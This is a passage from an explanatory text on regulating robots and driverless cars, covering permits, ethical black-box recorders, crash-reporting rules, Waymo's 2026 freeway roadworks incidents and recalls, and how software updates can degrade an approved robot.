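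The permits are a weaker test of the car. The company has to describe the operating domain and certify that its cars can handle it, and officials review the evidence but don't fully examine the car themselves. They can ask for more evidence, but they will probably miss any fault that the company missed.

Their power to act afterwards is more useful. The department can suspend or restrict a permit without waiting for an injury. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that in November the department restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits to roads other than freeways. Waymo's taxis kept running in the cities. A regulator that could only grant full permission or impose a complete ban might have hesitated longer, because a ban would have removed a service with a good injury record on city streets.

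### The ethical black box

Officials need to know what a robot did and why before they can decide whether to restrict it. In 2017 Alan Winfield, whose robot kept other robots out of a virtual hole, and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the robot's internal state, including its decisions. They argued that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that nobody could properly assign responsibility without it.

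Suppose the linen robot hits a patient who is lying on the floor under a dark blanket. The bruise shows only that they touched. With a recorder, an investigator could separate several explanations:

| What the record shows just before the impact | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The detector reported an empty corridor | Perception |
| The detector reported a person, and the robot kept going | A missing or wrong rule |
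| The software ordered a stop, and the wheels kept turning | Brakes or motor |
| A member of staff was steering by remote control | Human operation |

A robot run by a vision-language-action model would leave a less useful record. The box could store the camera image and the movement command, but the network outputs no explanation of why one led to the other. Investigators could still replay the image to see whether the network repeats the mistake, if the maker has kept the version that was running at the time.

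The recorder also creates an ethical problem, because a home robot's sensors pick up arguments, visitors and people getting dressed. It could overwrite its memory every few minutes and keep a recording only after a hard contact or a fall. That would protect privacy, but the evidence would be lost if the robot left somebody lying on the floor and neither event had occurred.

Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues later tried out the idea in staged accidents. Volunteers played the injured person and the witnesses, and others investigated using the robot's record. Staging accidents is a sensible and safe way to find out whether a recorder stores what investigators need, but it is a poor test of what happens when a company has a lot to lose. Cruise had video of its taxi dragging a pedestrian and still did not mention the dragging to several officials, so robots need to keep records and outsiders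 need a right to obtain them.

Some laws already require part of this. California's driverless cars must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision, but the rule doesn't cover incidents without one, such as a car driving through roadworks without hitting anything. Under the Machinery Regulation, autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data about their safety decisions, and authorities can request it for a year.

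### Who has to report an accident

American crash reporting has the same gap. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. A June 2025 revision gives them five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian. Without these reports, Teoh and colleagues could not have checked Waymo's figures, and Cruise paid a penalty for leaving out details. But the order does not cover the many early warnings that don't involve a crash.

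NHTSA can obtain information about other incidents if it knows what to ask for. In one investigation, it required Waymo to disclose any alleged case in which a car passed a school bus that was loading, unloading or preparing to do so. NHTSA had reason to ask because people outside the company had seen such cases. Education Week (2026) reports that cameras on school buses in Austin had recorded 23 illegal passes by driverless Waymos by late January 2026, so the school district did not have to rely on the company's account.

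Nobody has comparable data on home robots. An American maker must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission promptly when it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but it first has to decide that a defect caused the fall or crushed finger. EU product-safety law is broader and requires makers to report accidents in which a consumer product causes death or serious harm. Neither system records how many hours robots spend near people, so if ten households reported injuries from humanoids next year, officials could not tell whether the robots were more dangerous than other household products.

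Delivery robots that travel on pavements are generally not motor vehicles, so the federal crash order does not cover them. A city can make incident reporting a condition of its permit, but reports made under different local rules would be hard to combine, and a company could expand first in the cities with the weakest reporting requirements.

The simplest remedy would be to copy the order for driverless cars and correct its main omission. Makers of robots used around the public would report injuries, hours of use and a short list of serious near misses, such as a fall within reach of a person. Small firms would complain about the paperwork, and the complaint would be partly fair, but a maker that already receives data from its robots can generate most of the report automatically.

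### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo's difficulties in 2026 show how these checks work on one of the best-documented robot fleets in the world. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. By spring its cars were driving into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to submit, gives the history up to July, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the autumn incidents.

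| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned roadworks in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day, then recalls 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | None listed | Waymo installs new software and begins to return to freeways on 25 June |
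| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updates its software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries | California bars driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November |
| 19 November | None listed | Waymo, which has paused freeway rides nationwide, files two recalls covering 4,488 cars |

Detection worked fairly well. A Waymo committee met the day after the entries of 19 April and again the day after those of 18 May, and each time it took the cars off at least some freeways without an outside official having to order it.

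The repair was less successful. Waymo had found that its software sometimes failed to recognise roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update was meant to correct both errors and to slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help, but by October cars were entering closed lanes again. The published accounts do not establish whether the original fault remained or a different one caused the same behaviour.

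In the autumn the company was slower to restrict its cars. It responded to eight incidents in just over five weeks with a software update rather than a general halt. According to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, the update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, according to the same notice, three cars entered a coned-off stretch. Sataua dates the three-car incident to 5 November, which would put it before the update and make the update look more effective. The recall notice is probably more reliable, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, also places the incident in the previous week.

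That same week, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The Department of Motor Vehicles then called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed out that the incidents had followed the restrictions and corrections made after 18 May. Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem before the restriction can end.

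California can regulate driving only within its borders. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, only two of them in California. Waymo chose to pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. It was right to do so, because the same software would meet the same kind of cones there, but it acted only after the state had. The company continued to test on freeways with a person behind the wheel.

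The recalls changed little on the road. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no fix for it on 30 November, so it was keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished installing that fix on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

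A recall is useful even after the repair is done, because the company has to describe the fault and the dates in a public document. It also lets the regulator follow up. In another recall, Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing that remedy.

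### First-generation errors in an experienced fleet

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn without causing a collision or an injury, so the state's alarm is compatible with the company's good injury record. An injury count doesn't include the times a car narrowly missed a road worker or drove through a spot where, by luck, nobody was standing. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways.

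Waymo's car had already driven many miles in cities without a driver, so it was hardly a first-generation robot in the ordinary sense, but carrying passengers on freeways was new. The first-generation problem seems to return on a smaller scale whenever a company widens the operating domain. Experience on city streets helps only as far as the new roads resemble them.

That excuse does not apply to all these errors. Roadworks are one of the most predictable things on a freeway, and the closures in Phoenix were planned and signposted. The developer could have tested for that mistake on a closed course with a ramp, a sign and some cones. It would have been harder to foresee that a car would drive between the cones to avoid another hazard.

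The incidents also came in clusters. The published dates account for 24 entries from April to November, and at least 15 of them happened on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas if one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly. The 3 / n formula assumes that harmful events are independent. Because that assumption fails here, a long period without harmful events is weaker evidence of safety for a fleet than the formula implies.

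Because the entries were clustered, a simple control could also prevent some of them. As soon as one car enters a closure, the company could keep the rest of the fleet away from that stretch until a person has checked it. On the three worst days this would have prevented up to 12 entries, or fewer if the cars were following one another closely.

### When the approved robot changes

The school-bus case is the clearest evidence that an update can make an approved robot worse. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two interacted so that a car would stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus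 or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

An official who tested the car in July would have seen it wait correctly. Reviewing the update might not have helped either, because the update changed how the car predicted movement, and nobody would have classified it as a change to how the car responds to school buses.

The new version was in wide use by mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October. The company started installing a correction on 5 November and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. On 2 December it decided to issue a recall. No car had hit anyone as a result of the fault, but the police had issued 12 citations.

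Whether the correction worked is still in dispute. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into it on 9 November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). Both can be true if later changes fixed what the first correction did not. The absence of citations is better evidence here than it would be for most robots, because the buses carry cameras, but it comes almost a year after Waymo declared the repair complete.

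Regulators could require separate approval for every update, as if it were a new robot. If each approval took 30 days, an examiner might have caught the school-bus fault in August, but if not, the correction would also have been delayed by 30 days. The 12 citations came over about 50 days, so at that rate the delay would have added about seven more. The wait would be much harder to defend if the fault were injuring people.

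Reviewing only important updates works only if someone can recognise which ones are important. The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned. A maker that plans monthly updates from the start may therefore be able to avoid reassessment. The August release would have looked minor to anyone who judged it by its purpose.

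A better approach is to approve the company's procedure for making changes. The company would run the same tests on every version, whatever the update was meant to do, release it to a few machines first, and keep the previous version ready to reinstall. Waymo already installs software in steps, but a small group of cars encounters few school buses, so this catches common faults much sooner than rare ones. Going back to the earlier software in October might have stopped the illegal passes before the correction was ready, though it would have removed whatever the August release had improved.

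Some protections can be independent of software updates. If a mechanical limit holds the linen robot below a certain speed, a laboratory measurement of its impact remains valid whatever software it runs. But the 1,000 trials with a dummy on the floor have to be repeated when the software changes, because a new detector may miss what the old one found. Those trials take two weeks, so a maker that sends out new software every month would spend nearly half its time repeating them. It could automate the trials, or update the robot less often and keep urgent repairs small enough to test quickly.
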